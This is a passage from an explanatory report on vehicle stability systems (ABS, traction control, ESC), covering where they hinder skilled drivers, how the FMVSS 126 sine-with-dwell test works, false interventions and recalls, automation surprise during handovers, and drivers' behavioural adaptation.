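The evidence on snow is weaker. Eddie's *Ice, ABS, and Temperature* (1994) found that ABS gave slightly better braking under most conditions on ice and snow, but the car braked somewhat better without it on fresh snow over pavement just below freezing. Drivers often lost directional control with ABS off, but never with it on.

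Comfort and Ryan (2002), in *Effect of Vehicle Parameters on the Friction Coefficients Measured by Decelerometers*, tested vehicles on prepared winter surfaces at a Canadian airport. ABS made no difference on the slipperiest surfaces and helped some vehicles slightly on the others. In a few further tests with ABS off, 3 to 5 centimetres of loose snow on top of packed snow raised the friction coefficient from about 0.24 to 0.33 for one vehicle. That fits the idea that a wedge of snow helps slow the car, but they did not run a matching test with ABS on. They also took the two measurements on different days, and Eddie found that a change in temperature alone could double or halve the grip.

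So on a straight gravel road with an obstacle ahead, a driver is clearly worse off with ABS, unless there is room to steer around the obstacle. This has little to do with skill, because a driver who panics in a car without ABS locks the wheels by accident and also gets the shorter stop.

Engineers could recover some of the lost braking by letting the wheels slip more, but Forkenbrock and colleagues point out that this would make the car turn less well while braking. An ABS that locked the wheels only when they pointed straight ahead would avoid part of that problem. The Truth About Cars' *Disabling ABS to Drive in The Snow Is An 'Extremely Bad Idea'* (2016) quotes an expert who accepts that this would work on a highly deformable test surface, but still advises drivers to leave ABS on because it lets them steer. Some off-road vehicles now detect sand, mud or gravel and adjust their ABS to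 suit.

### Spinning the wheels to climb or get unstuck

A spinning tyre can dig through snow or mud to firmer ground. A driver whose car is stuck in a hollow can also rock it, using short bursts of power forwards and backwards until it has enough momentum to roll out. Both techniques require the driver to hold the accelerator down while the wheels spin. Traction control stops the wheelspin, so the car may stay stuck.

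ESC can also hinder a driver trying to free a stuck car. NHTSA explained in its 2007 rule that spinning wheels can make a stuck car appear to be moving, which may trigger ESC. The current rule does not require ESC to work below 20 km/h, but a wheel with a radius of 0.3 metres reaches the equivalent of that speed at three turns per second, which is easy to exceed in deep snow.

On a hard, slippery hill, however, wheelspin reduces grip. A front-wheel-drive car with 60 percent of its weight on its front wheels can climb a slope of about 12 percent at best if the friction coefficient is 0.2. If the tyres lose 15 percent of their grip when they slide, as a locked wheel can on a hard road, the limit falls to about 10 percent. Traction control could therefore get the car up an 11 percent slope that it couldn't climb with its wheels spinning.

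Traction control leaves the driver worse off only where spinning the wheels would dig down to firmer ground, or where the car has to be rocked free. This is a nuisance, but the car is nearly stationary, and switching the system off usually solves the problem.

### Using the throttle to straighten a front-wheel-drive car

When the tail of a front-wheel-drive car slides out, a skilled driver countersteers and gently accelerates. Accelerating shifts weight onto the rear tyres, giving them more grip. It also uses some of the front tyres' grip, so they push the nose into the bend less strongly. Lifting off the accelerator, as most people do when frightened, takes weight off the rear tyres and can make the slide worse.

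ESC usually cuts engine torque during such a slide, so the driver gets less power than they ask for with the pedal. Pressing harder does not override ESC. NHTSA's *Standard No. 126; Electronic stability control systems* (2014), the current US rule, requires ESC to keep working while the driver accelerates.

A rough calculation suggests that the driver loses little. In a 1.6-tonne car on snow with a friction coefficient of 0.3, each front tyre has about 1,200 newtons of grip, all of it initially used for turning. If the driver accelerates with half of that grip, the moment turning the nose into the bend falls by about 420 newton-metres, and the extra weight on the rear tyres adds roughly another 100 to this effect. If ESC instead brakes the outer front wheel with 90 percent of its grip, the moment changes by about 1,700 newton-metres, using the same dimensions as the earlier example on asphalt.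 The driver can countersteer in either case. ESC also slows the car instead of speeding it up.

The throttle has a clearer advantage when engine braking caused the slide, because a little power restores the rear tyres' grip without adding much speed. The rule allows manufacturers to design ESC that raises engine torque as well as cutting it, so the system need not block this remedy.

### Holding a slide with throttle and countersteer

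In a drift, the driver of a rear-wheel-drive car uses power to keep the rear tyres sliding and countersteers to stop the car from spinning, constantly making small adjustments to the throttle and steering. ESC treats the drift as ordinary oversteer and ends it.

Preventing a drift takes away a skill that many enthusiasts enjoy, but on a paved road it rarely removes a way to avoid a crash. A drifting car cannot take a tighter bend than its grip allows, and power used to keep the rear tyres sliding does not help to slow the car. Drifting also needs more room. A car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide takes up about 3.2 metres of road when it slides at an angle of 20 degrees, almost a whole lane.

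Drifting makes more sense on gravel. A tyre sliding sideways pushes against the loose material beside it, which adds side force. Silberberg's model of soft ground includes this effect. A rally driver may also want the car to point towards the next bend before reaching it. These are good reasons to drift on a closed stage, where there is no oncoming traffic.

### Turning the car with the handbrake or left-foot braking

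Pulling a cable-operated handbrake locks the rear wheels, and if the driver steers at the same moment, the car swings round. ESC can oppose the rotation, but it cannot release the rear wheels while the driver holds the handbrake on. Many newer cars have an electric parking brake instead, and holding its switch at speed typically brings the car to a controlled stop. The driver therefore loses a quick way to turn round in a narrow space, which matters in a rally or a car park stunt but hardly ever in traffic.

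In left-foot braking, the driver of a front-wheel-drive car keeps the right foot on the accelerator and brakes with the left. The engine cancels much of the braking at the front wheels, while the rear brakes work normally. Suppose each tyre has 1,200 newtons of grip on snow. The brakes apply 1,000 newtons to each front wheel and 800 to each rear wheel, while the engine drives each front wheel forward with 900. The front tyres keep almost all their side force for turning, but the rear tyres keep only about 75 percent, so the car turns more sharply.

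Several systems can interfere when a skilled driver uses the brakes to help turn the car. ABS stops the rear wheels from locking, ESC limits the rotation, and many newer cars cut engine power when the driver presses both pedals. But when a car understeers, ESC can help it turn more precisely than the driver can, by braking only the inner rear wheel.

### What no driver can do

A driver with only one brake pedal is at the greatest disadvantage when one side of the car is on ice and the other on asphalt. If the friction coefficient is 0.2 on the left and 0.8 on the right, a driver who keeps all the wheels rolling can slow the car at only about 0.2 g, because the left-hand tyres limit how hard the driver can brake. Controlling each wheel separately could in principle give 0.5 g, although real systems brake less hard than that to keep the car from being pulled sideways.

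Forkenbrock and colleagues tested hard braking in nine vehicles with asphalt on one side and a slippery wet coating on the other. Without ABS, every vehicle rotated out of its lane. Two of them stopped in a shorter distance than with ABS, but they strayed almost 3 metres from a lane 3.7 metres wide. With ABS, the driver easily kept all nine under control.

On ordinary surfaces, the driver also tried to stop shorter than ABS by adjusting the brake pedal pressure himself. He had six attempts at each stop, compared with three for ABS, and only the shortest counted, whereas a driver in an emergency gets one attempt. ABS still stopped shorter in all nine vehicles on both dry concrete and wet polished concrete. His clearest win was on a dry curve, in a vehicle whose ABS kept the brake pressure unusually low during hard cornering.

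### How the American rule tests stability and steering

A manufacturer could make a car very stable by making it respond less to steering. The American rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 126 (FMVSS 126), guards against this by testing stability and responsiveness in the same manoeuvre, called the sine with dwell. The car coasts at 80 km/h while a machine turns the steering wheel sharply one way, then the other, holds it there briefly and returns it to straight ahead. The machine repeats this with larger and larger steering movements.

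The sine-dwell manoeuvre is severe enough to make most cars without ESC spin, according to NHTSA. *Sine-dwell testing*, by the steering-robot maker AB Dynamics, explains that no human can steer quickly enough to perform it. The rule's test therefore measures how a car responds to a fixed steering command, not what a skilled driver might do next.

To meet the stability requirement, the car has to stop rotating soon after the steering wheel is straight. One second later, its yaw rate must be no more than 35 percent of the peak it reached after the steering changed direction. After 1.75 seconds, the limit is 20 percent. If a car's yaw rate peaked at 30 degrees per second, it would have to be no more than 10.5 degrees per second at the first check and 6 at the second.

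To pass the responsiveness test, a car's centre of mass must have moved at least 1.83 metres sideways 1.07 seconds after the steering begins, or 1.52 metres if the vehicle is rated above 3,500 kilograms. The test applies only when the steering angle is at least five times the angle that produces a steady sideways acceleration of 0.3 g. If a car needs 30 degrees at the steering wheel to reach 0.3 g, the test applies from 150 degrees.

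Moving 1.83 metres in that time takes an average sideways acceleration of about a third of gravity. The requirement prevents ESC from keeping a car stable by severely limiting how much it turns, but only on the dry pavement specified in the rule, which has a friction coefficient of 0.9. On snow with a coefficient of 0.3, even a car that used all its grip from the start would move less than 1.7 metres. The rule has no test on gravel or snow, where most conflicts between ESC and skilled drivers occur.

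NHTSA's rule also has no test of understeer. The agency had not found a practical, repeatable one and expected it to take several years to develop. Instead, the rule requires manufacturers to fit equipment that can correct understeer and to explain, if NHTSA asks, how their software uses that equipment.

Other countries use much the same test. CarSim's *The Sine with Dwell Test*, from a maker of simulation software, describes the original United Nations requirements as more or less a copy of the American ones. The UN requirements began as part of a rule on brakes and later became a separate rule, UN Regulation No. 140, according to GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle legislation. Transport Canada's *Electronic Stability Control Systems for Light Vehicles* (2025), the version of the Canadian standard that took effect in August 2025, also keeps the sine with dwell test.

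### What "off" and "sport" really disable

FMVSS 126 allows manufacturers to fit an "ESC Off" switch but does not require one. NHTSA allowed the switch mainly because drivers sometimes need wheelspin to get out of deep snow, and because some who could not switch ESC off temporarily might find a way to disable it permanently, which seemed less safe.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety accepted a switch to turn off electronic stability control (ESC) in mud, gravel and snow, but not for driving enjoyment, and wanted drivers to have to hold it down or press it in a sequence. Consumers Union worried that people would forget to turn ESC back on, and proposed that it should come back on automatically at 40 km/h. NHTSA declined to require this because it would frustrate people driving on a track, who might then disable the system themselves. Manufacturers can still include this feature.

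The rule requires ESC to come back on when the driver restarts the car, except in some four-wheel-drive settings. One exception covers low-range gearing for slow off-road driving. Another covers settings that lock the front and rear axles together for faster driving on snow, sand or dirt, but the car must still pass the stability test in that setting.

A system switched "off" may still be partly working. Under the rule, "off" means any mode in which the car no longer has to pass the tests, and the manufacturer decides how much help remains. NHTSA noted in 2007 that existing systems kept some safety benefit when switched off. Honda's could override the switch in some situations, such as when a tyre was low on pressure.

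A driver cannot tell from the name "sport" how much of ESC remains active. A sport mode may allow a larger slide and still pass NHTSA's tests, or it may disable most of ESC. The "ESC Off" warning light is a better guide. NHTSA's test procedure, *TP-126 Electronic Stability Control Systems*, requires a car to pass in every mode that leaves this light unlit, with some exceptions. If the light is on, the car might still pass, because manufacturers may also use the light for a milder mode, but the driver cannot assume that it would.

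The switch can let a driver spin the wheels and, if it turns off enough of the system, drift. It usually leaves ABS on. Forkenbrock and colleagues had to replace a fuse with their own switch to disable ABS. The ordinary driver therefore has no easy way to get the shorter stops on gravel that are possible without ABS, even though the evidence is strongest for this loss.

### How many drivers lose out

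There seems to be no reliable count of drivers who can hold a slide or use left-foot braking in an emergency. The number is probably small, since NHTSA considers an average driver in a panic unlikely even to countersteer. Skid training can teach some of these techniques, but they are easier to use on a track, where the driver expects the skid, than in an unexpected skid on the road.

Loose surfaces are common in some regions. Macnabb and colleagues wrote in 1998 that western Canada and the western United States had roughly equal lengths of paved and unpaved road. But unpaved roads carry much less traffic, and Forkenbrock and colleagues observed that most cars spend far more time on smooth pavement. The longer stops on loose surfaces therefore matter to most drivers on only a few trips a year, though they are a daily disadvantage for someone who lives at the end of a gravel road.

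A simulation gives some idea of how the value of ESC changes with the driver's ability. *Effects of electronic control systems on autonomous vehicle performance in granular terrain* (Jelinek, Dickerson and colleagues, 2025) simulated an off-road vehicle steered by software through a double lane change on dry sand. With poorly tuned steering, the vehicle failed the test at 36 km/h without ESC and passed with it. With better-tuned steering, it passed at 54 km/h without ESC. ESC then raised the limit only to 58 km/h, and only if it braked very gently, since the vehicle failed at that speed with somewhat stronger braking.

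This result came from software rather than human drivers, and it depended on the steering method. With a second method, ESC brought no gain once the steering was well tuned. Still, it is plausible that ESC also helps people most when they steer poorly, and that when they steer well it has less to correct and a clumsy intervention does more harm.

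## How an automatic intervention can surprise the driver

The term "automation surprise" comes from research on airline cockpits. Sarter, Woods and Billings used it in 1997 for situations in which the crew did not expect what the automatic flight system did or failed to do. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, list the questions pilots asked about such incidents: what is it doing now, why did it do this, what will it do next, and how did I get into this mode?

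The cause usually comes well before the surprise. A pilot enters a wrong setting, or the system changes mode by itself because of a sensor reading, and the pilot then has a false idea of what the aircraft will do. The displays show the true state, but crews mostly discovered the mistake when the aircraft behaved oddly, for example by flying through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then they might have too little time to recover. Woods and Sarter found the risk greatest when a system acts without an instruction, its users don't fully understand it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

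ESC acts without an instruction from the driver and gives only weak feedback through some noise, a slight tug and perhaps a flashing lamp. Many drivers probably also understand it poorly. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (Paula, Bauder and colleagues, 2023) cites an American survey in which 90 percent of participants regularly used partly automated driving but did not know or understand the limits described in the manual. Drivers have even less reason to read about ESC, because they never have to switch it on.

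ESC differs from an autopilot in other ways. An autopilot follows a plan for minutes or hours, which gives a misunderstanding time to grow, whereas ESC follows the current steering angle and often finishes intervening before the driver could wonder what it will do next. ESC also has few modes. In most cars it is on, partly or fully off, or disabled by a fault. The cockpit research therefore applies best to misunderstandings that can last a whole journey, such as a driver's belief that ESC is working when it has shut down.

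Researchers disagree about what to fix when automation surprises its operator. Woods and Sarter argued that coordination between the pilot and the automation had broken down, and blamed neither one. *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century* (Dekker, 2019) describes a continuing split between judging the individual's thinking against a norm and studying how people and machines make sense of a situation together. Applied to cars, the first approach points towards training drivers and the second towards clearer signals from the car.

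### Interventions the driver feels but cannot explain

When ABS activates, the brake pedal pulses and the pump makes a grinding noise. A driver who has never braked that hard may think the brakes are failing and release the pedal. Releasing it for half a second at 80 km/h would add about 11 metres to the stopping distance. In an NHTSA track experiment that varied the strength of the pulsing, ABS still significantly reduced crashes on wet pavement compared with conventional brakes.

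A torque cut can be more alarming, because it feels like an engine failure. A driver pulling out of an icy side road may have to travel 12 metres to clear the path of an approaching car. This would take 2.8 seconds at the 3 metres per second squared the driver expects. With a friction coefficient of 0.2, a front-wheel-drive car with 60 percent of its weight on the front wheels can accelerate at only about 1.2 metres per second squared, so it needs 4.5 seconds. In the extra time, a car approaching at 80 km/h travels nearly 40 metres.

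Without traction control, the wheels would have spun and the delay would probably have been slightly longer. But most drivers recognise the noise of spinning wheels, whereas a quiet engine that does not respond to the accelerator suggests a breakdown. The driver may then stop halfway across the road when it would be better to keep going.

A driver has few clues that ESC is braking a single wheel. *Einfluss der haptischen Rückmeldung am Lenkrad auf das Fahrerverhalten bei automatischen Eingriffen* (Schneider, 2017), a German thesis on automatic steering, reports that the driver notices braking on one side mainly by seeing the car change direction and feeling the sideways acceleration. The steering wheel does not move. During the braking, the same steering movement can turn the car more or less than usual, and the driver's correction may strengthen or weaken the effect of the brakes.

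A dashboard lamp can show what happened, but only if the driver looks at it, and a driver in a skid should be looking at the road. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2008), an amendment to the American ESC rule, lets manufacturers flash the ESC fault lamp while ESC or a related system is operating. A flashing lamp then means that the system is working, and a steady lamp means that it has a fault. The driver has to tell the two signals apart, and Woods and Sarter warned that tasks of this kind pile up exactly when people have the least time for them.

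### Braking when the car is not skidding

ESC can brake a car that is driving normally if a sensor gives a false reading. Suppose the car is going straight, but a faulty yaw rate sensor shows it rotating left at 5 degrees per second. The reference yaw rate is zero, so the computer calculates that the tail is sliding and brakes the right front wheel. The car pulls to the right for no reason the driver can see.

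In March 2013, Honda recalled about 183,600 vehicles in the United States because their stability control could brake without cause. NHTSA's *Vehicle Stability Assist Malfunction* (2013) describes two faults, a damaged capacitor in the control unit and a loose electrical ground connection. With the damaged capacitor, the system could brake lightly for a fraction of a second. If the driver pressed the brake pedal during the malfunction, even gently, the system could rapidly increase the braking force. Releasing the pedal stopped the extra braking, but few people would think to do that in a car that is behaving strangely. The brake lights did not come on for the unexpected braking, so drivers behind had no warning.

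NHTSA counted 106 incidents among the 87,803 Honda Pilots it investigated, all from the 2005 model year. That is about one for every 830 vehicles, though owners probably did not report every case. Many of the reports described significant braking, but none of the 106 incidents led to a crash or an injury. NHTSA also examined a crash that killed two people and did not find enough evidence to connect it with the system. It separately counted 25 brief activations caused by a faulty yaw rate sensor, in which the pull was typically mild.

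False braking by other systems can be more dangerous than an ESC fault. In May 2026, Hyundai recalled 421,078 vehicles in the United States because software in the front camera could trigger emergency braking too early, as Sharma (2026) reported in *Hyundai Recalling 421,000 US Vehicles Over Software Brake Issue*. Consumer Reports lists four injuries and four crashes in which another vehicle hit a Hyundai from behind. Emergency braking is designed to slow the whole car hard, so the danger came from vehicles behind. An ESC fault is more likely to pull the car sideways, which the driver can counter by steering.

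### How well drivers control a false intervention

Drivers respond very quickly when the steering wheel moves by itself. In the experiments that Schneider reviews, a motor suddenly applied a false turning force to the wheel. Drivers began to resist within about a tenth of a second and were turning the wheel back after about two tenths. They took roughly a tenth of a second longer when the force built up gradually, and its strength did not affect their reaction time.

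Schneider knew of no such timings for false braking on one side. Drivers may respond later to it, since they feel no sudden force at the steering wheel. A 1983 simulator experiment by Wierwille, Casali and Repa, also in Schneider's review, may be a better guide. Drivers in the experiment reacted to sudden crosswinds after 0.44 seconds if the simulator moved, and after 0.56 seconds if they could only see the car change direction.

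Simmermacher (2013), in *Objektive Beherrschbarkeit von Gierstörungen in Bremsmanövern*, studied how much unwanted rotation an ordinary driver can handle. The study tested about 100 drivers on a track and about 100 in a simulator at the carmaker Daimler. When the driver braked, the car steered its own rear wheels slightly, which made it rotate at up to about 16 degrees per second if the driver didn't correct it. The drivers had to stay in a lane marked with cones.

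Simmermacher showed that drivers kept safely to the lane with disturbances of up to 7 or 8 degrees per second at 80 to 120 km/h, and up to 6 degrees per second at 180 km/h. Earlier recommendations, based on how safe the car felt to people, ranged from 2.5 to 12 degrees per second. For the same disturbance, drivers strayed about 36 percent further at 180 km/h than at 120 km/h. Bends were harder, and drivers braking in a bend at 80 km/h left the lane in about 26 percent of runs. They had some difficulty there even without a disturbance.

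These limits leave the driver little time to react. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. If its path curves by 7.5 degrees per second at 80 km/h, the car drifts about 0.3 metres in the 0.44 seconds that drivers needed to react to the crosswind. It reaches the edge of the lane after about 0.75 seconds.

Simmermacher also compared disturbances linked to the driver's braking with ones that came without warning while the driver was not braking. On a straight road at 80 km/h, drivers stayed on course equally well in both cases. Surprise seems to matter less than the size of the disturbance, at least for people on a marked course who know they are in an experiment. The limits also assume that the tyres have spare grip. They correspond to a sideways acceleration of about 3 metres per second squared, which is all the tyres can provide on snow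 with a friction coefficient of 0.3.

*Single wheel hub motor failures and their impact* (2016), a simulator study of electric cars with a motor in each wheel, found that the failure of one motor could cause critical situations at motorway speeds, and that drivers clearly had to counteract it. Such a failure resembles false ESC braking because one wheel pulls the car to the side.

Drivers may also resist an intervention that is correct. In *Driver behavior following an automatic steering intervention* by Fricke, Schieben and colleagues (2015), 40 people in a simulator faced a collision they could not avoid, and the car steered automatically. The researchers then repeated the test after telling the drivers to hold the wheel loosely, and finally had the car steer by mistake. Schneider notes that in several studies drivers' reactions made emergency steering less effective, especially when they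 could feel it through the steering wheel. When the car steered by mistake, the same resistance reduced how far it moved sideways.

This complicates the advice to give people more feedback. ESC uses the brakes and doesn't move the steering wheel, so drivers know less about what it is doing but are also less likely to counteract it. They can still steer against it, particularly in a deep skid.

False braking in a straight line produced much worse reactions than false steering. Paula and colleagues put 32 people in a moving simulator with a truck behind them. The car mistook a turning vehicle for an obstacle, sounded a warning and braked at 5 metres per second squared or more. Drivers could cancel the braking by pressing the accelerator, and had several seconds to do so, since a car braking at that rate from 100 km/h takes 5.6 seconds to stop. Only seven cancelled it, while nine did nothing,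 seven pressed the brake, and nine put a foot on the accelerator without pressing it.

Half of the 32 had read instructions on how to override the braking, but only two of them were among the seven who succeeded. Five of the seven hesitated over the accelerator, and one took about two seconds to press it after first moving their foot. Drivers steer back into their lane all day but rarely accelerate when the car sounds a collision warning, and reading about it once did not help. The accelerator does not override ESC, so the result does not carry over directly, but it suggests that a page in the manual is poor preparation for any rare intervention.

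### When the system has switched itself off

When the computer detects a fault in one of its sensors, it usually switches ESC off, because braking on false information could be worse than not braking. The car feels the same in ordinary driving, so the driver may not feel any difference until the car skids and ESC doesn't correct it.

In June 2026, Chrysler reported a software fault that could disable ESC and electronic brake assist in new Jeeps. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V414* (2026) lists 8,628 Grand Wagoneers, built between 10 June 2025 and 16 February 2026. Pickup Truck Talk's *2026 Jeep Grand Wagoneer, Grand Wagoneer L Recall* (2026) gives a total of 11,980 vehicles, including the longer Grand Wagoneer L. Chrysler estimated that all of them had the defect, but ESC did not necessarily fail in every one.

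The American rule requires a lamp that warns of an ESC fault, but NHTSA's 2008 amendment allows related systems to share that lamp, so a driver may not be able to tell which function has failed. Drivers can also easily ignore a lamp that has been on for weeks while the car seems to drive normally. Woods and Sarter found a similar pattern in cockpits, where the information was displayed but crews noticed the problem only when the aircraft behaved unexpectedly.

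Many traction control systems temporarily stop braking a spinning wheel when its brake gets too hot. On a long, snowy climb, a car may therefore get round several bends and then struggle on the next, even though the road conditions and the driver's technique are the same.

### When a steady car hides a slippery road

A driver can tell that the road is slippery when a wheel spins or the rear of the car twitches. If stability and traction control suppress these signs, the driver may not notice the ice until the car fails to stop or turn.

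Suppose a driver pulls away on ice with a friction coefficient of 0.2, pressing the accelerator hard enough to gain speed at 2 metres per second squared if the tyres had enough grip. In a front-wheel-drive car without traction control, the wheels spin and the engine races. With traction control, the car moves off smoothly at about 1.2 metres per second squared, and a lamp may flash. The driver could take this for a slightly sluggish start. But stopping from 50 km/h on the same ice takes about 49 metres, compared with 11 on dry asphalt with a coefficient of 0.9. Four-wheel drive makes the ice even harder to notice, because all four tyres drive the car and it can pull away at almost 2 metres per second squared, but the stopping distance is still 49 metres.

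The margin in a bend can also disappear quickly. On snow with a friction coefficient of 0.3, a car can take a bend with a radius of 250 metres at up to 98 km/h. If the coefficient falls to 0.25, the limit drops to 89 km/h. A driver at 90 km/h would get round a bend with the higher coefficient and run wide in the next if it had the lower one, although the road looked the same. In a car without ESC, the tail might have moved a little in the first bend when the driver lifted off the accelerator. ESC can stop that movement before the driver notices it.

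Pilots in Woods and Sarter's research complained similarly that changes could creep in unless they stared at the automation. In cars, losing the warning is a real disadvantage, but mainly for drivers who could have read it and survived it. An experienced winter driver would probably have slowed down after the first twitch. A less experienced one might have missed it or reacted badly, and without ESC that twitch could have become a spin. ESC also cuts engine power, which removes some of the excess speed.

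### When cruise control and lane centring hand back control

Adaptive cruise control keeps the car at a set speed and a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, and lane centring steers it along its lane. On many cars, one or both switch off when ESC or traction control intervenes. The driver may then have to take over just as the tyres begin to slide.

Cruise control makes the change more abrupt because the driver's foot is not on the accelerator. When cruise control cuts out, the car slows as if the driver had suddenly lifted off the accelerator, which can make the driven wheels slip on snow. If the front tyres are already sliding wide, a lane-centring system that steers only by the car's position in the lane would turn the wheels further into the bend, and the driver would take over with too much steering already applied.

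Drivers generally respond more slowly when they have not been steering. Paula and colleagues cite an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which a sudden crosswind pushed the car out of its lane. Drivers who were steering reacted after 0.69 seconds on average, while those using partly automated driving took 1.27 seconds. Paula and colleagues also cite an experiment by Young and colleagues in which the automation did not respond to a braking vehicle ahead, and drivers braked 1.0 to 1.5 seconds later than in manual driving. In a further study, people who knew the system's limits and had experience with it could brake as quickly as in manual driving.

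In Paula and colleagues' test, the automation drove faultlessly for almost 9 kilometres, then entered a 190-metre-radius bend too fast. International rules limit the sideways acceleration of such systems to 3 metres per second squared, so the car could not turn sharply enough and drifted towards an oncoming car. One of the 32 drivers had chosen to steer through the bend. The other 31 all crossed the centre line and spent an average of 1.9 seconds and 40 metres in the wrong lane. Of these, 29 did not have their hands on the wheel and took an average of 0.44 seconds to put them there and start steering. The car warned them about a third of a second after it had crossed the line.

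This happened on a dry road, where the tyres could provide far more than 3 metres per second squared. The drivers only had to turn the wheel further, and 30 of the 31 did so without braking. On snow with a friction coefficient of 0.3, the automation's limit would be almost the same as the tyres'. A driver who took over there would have hardly any grip left, and turning the wheel further would not help.

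An earlier warning would help, but it is difficult to provide. NHTSA tested cruise control warnings with 60 people, who each drove a simulator for 35 minutes. The car needed to brake fourteen times. Cruise control could handle twelve of these, but the driver had to step in for the two severe ones. The warnings combined a visual icon with a sound, a vibrating seat, a pulse of the brakes or all three. A car can detect that a vehicle ahead is braking too hard for its cruise control, but it usually cannot measure the grip of the road ahead, so a warning about ice may come only once the tyres are slipping.

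A half-second delay can matter a great deal in a skid. In the earlier example, the car rotates at 15 degrees per second on snow while its path curves at only 6.7, so its sideslip angle grows by about 8 degrees every second. If ESC did nothing and drivers reacted as quickly as they did to the crosswind, the angle would be almost 6 degrees when a driver who was already steering responded, and more than 10 degrees when a driver using automation did. By then, steering would have much less effect on a slippery road. ESC would normally slow the rotation during that time, so a handover is far more dangerous if ESC has also failed.

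## Whether drivers take more risk because the systems are there

Drivers who feel protected may go faster, follow more closely or pay less attention to the road. Researchers call this behavioural adaptation if it follows the introduction of a safety system and its designers did not intend it. *Meta-analysis of the safety effect of electronic stability control* (af Wåhlberg and Dorn, 2024) notes good evidence that it happens with some safety measures, but researchers know little about why it happens with only some of them or how long it takes.

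### What the theories predict for ESC

Gerald Wilde, a psychologist in Canada, proposed the boldest theory, risk homeostasis, in 1982. He argued that each driver has a target level of risk, which depends on what they expect to gain or lose by driving more dangerously. Drivers compare the risk they perceive with this target and adjust their driving until the two match, much as a thermostat holds a room at a set temperature. In his theory, if a new system makes driving safer, drivers take more risk until the number of crashes per hour of driving returns to its old level. Only measures that lower the target, such as rewards for driving without a crash, would bring a lasting improvement.

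A more modest view is that drivers give back only part of the benefit. The offset is the share they give back:

offset = 1 − (actual reduction in crashes / reduction expected if nobody drove differently)

If ESC would cut fatal crashes by 40 percent with unchanged driving but actually cuts them by 30 percent, changes in driving have offset a quarter of the benefit. Under risk homeostasis, they would eventually offset all of it. The offset may also depend on the type of system. *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997), a study of taxis in Oslo, tested whether drivers compensate more for a system that prevents crashes than for one that only reduces injuries. If they do, ESC should lead to more adaptation than an airbag.

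Other researchers doubt that people adapt to a benefit they don't notice. Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001) wrote in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1* that, to adapt, drivers must presumably know that their car has ABS or feel a difference in how it performs.

These views lead to different expectations for ESC, which most drivers rarely feel working. If Wilde is right, the fall in crashes should fade as people learn that driving has become safer, even if they learn it from other people's experience. If drivers adapt only to benefits they notice, then only those who know about ESC and trust it, or who often feel it working, for example on snowy roads, should adapt.

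But a driver could also adapt to ESC without having heard of it or noticed any benefit from it. When ESC hides the signs of a slippery road, the driver notices no trouble and so has less reason to slow down.

Whether drivers take more risk with ESC depends largely on what they try to keep constant, since they cannot observe their own crash risk directly. *What determines drivers' speed?* (Melman, Abbink and colleagues, 2018) compared three candidates in a driving simulator: felt risk, measured by the electrical response of the skin; difficulty, measured by the effort drivers reported; and safety margin, measured by the time left before the car would cross the edge of its lane. ESC does not widen the lane, so a driver who keeps the same time to the edge has no reason to speed up. A driver who goes by felt risk might speed up if knowing about ESC makes a wet road less frightening.

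### What drivers say

In Canada, researchers telephoned 500 randomly selected drivers and another 1,017 who drove 2006 to 2008 models with ESC. Of the drivers with ESC, 23 percent had never heard of it, and only 63 percent knew that their own car had it. Among those who knew, 90 percent thought it made driving safer and trusted it to work in an emergency. Twenty-three percent of the same group, or about 14 percent of all the drivers with ESC, had noticed lasting changes in their driving since they got the car. These changes weren't necessarily dangerous, but the researchers concluded that some drivers would probably adapt. They also thought that the benefit of ESC probably outweighed any increase in unsafe driving.

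*Car drivers perceptions of Electronic Stability Control (ESC) and Anti-lock Braking Systems* (Vadeby, 2009) describes a Swedish survey with more direct questions about risk. The questionnaire was sent to the drivers of 1,000 cars with ESC and 1,000 without. In one scenario, the driver decides to drive at the speed limit of 90 km/h on a badly rutted country road with large puddles, in pouring rain. Drivers rated on a seven-point scale how likely they were to do this if their car had ESC and if it did not. In another scenario, they were in a hurry on a wet road and drove right up behind a slower car to make it speed up, with or without ABS.

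In both scenarios, people said they were more likely to take the risk with the system than without it, by about the same amount. Drivers aged 18 to 29 were among the most willing to take risks in either case. For the puddles, men were more willing than women, and drivers' attitude to driving that way best predicted their answers. For the car in front, the best predictor was how much control they felt they had.

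People who drive faster through large puddles because they have ESC are relying on a system that can do little if the car aquaplanes.

The questionnaire answers are still weak evidence of how people drive. Only 48 percent of those who received the questionnaire replied, and 74 percent of those who replied were men. Asking the same person to imagine a car with ESC and then one without also encourages different answers. Vadeby points out that nobody observed real driving, and that the answers might partly reflect how people think the system is meant to work.

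About 90 percent of the drivers with ESC knew they had it, but more than 35 percent of those without it thought they had it. If people drive less carefully because they believe their car has ESC, some of these drivers are taking extra risk without its protection. In a 1998 American telephone survey about ABS, 18 percent of drivers did not know whether their car had it. Mazzae and colleagues asked how drivers could be adapting to a system many of them knew so little about.

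### What drivers do with ABS

Drivers seem to drive faster with ABS when they have just practised emergency braking with it. In a track experiment by Smiley and Rochford, which Mazzae and colleagues summarise, 40 people drove with ABS and 40 without. Half of those with ABS heard an explanation of its benefits and then practised emergency braking for 30 minutes. They then drove faster than people without ABS, on both wet and dry surfaces. The other half heard only the explanation and did not drive significantly faster.

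This fits the idea that people adapt to a benefit they notice, but the experiment also drew the drivers' attention to the brakes. In a later NHTSA experiment, drivers thought they were in a study of normal driving until a foam car suddenly moved into their path. Those with ABS had received instructions and a chance to practise, but they pressed the pedal no harder than the others. On dry pavement, 69 percent of all drivers braked too gently to activate ABS or lock the wheels. A driver could own a car with ABS for years without feeling it work in an emergency.

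Taxi drivers spend far more time on the road than most drivers, so they have more chances to learn what their brakes can do. Researchers in Munich tested Wilde's theory by randomly assigning taxi drivers to cars with and without ABS. Random assignment prevented more careful drivers from choosing the safer cars, a problem in most other research on safety systems. The researchers collected crash data from 1981 to 1983 and data on acceleration, behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

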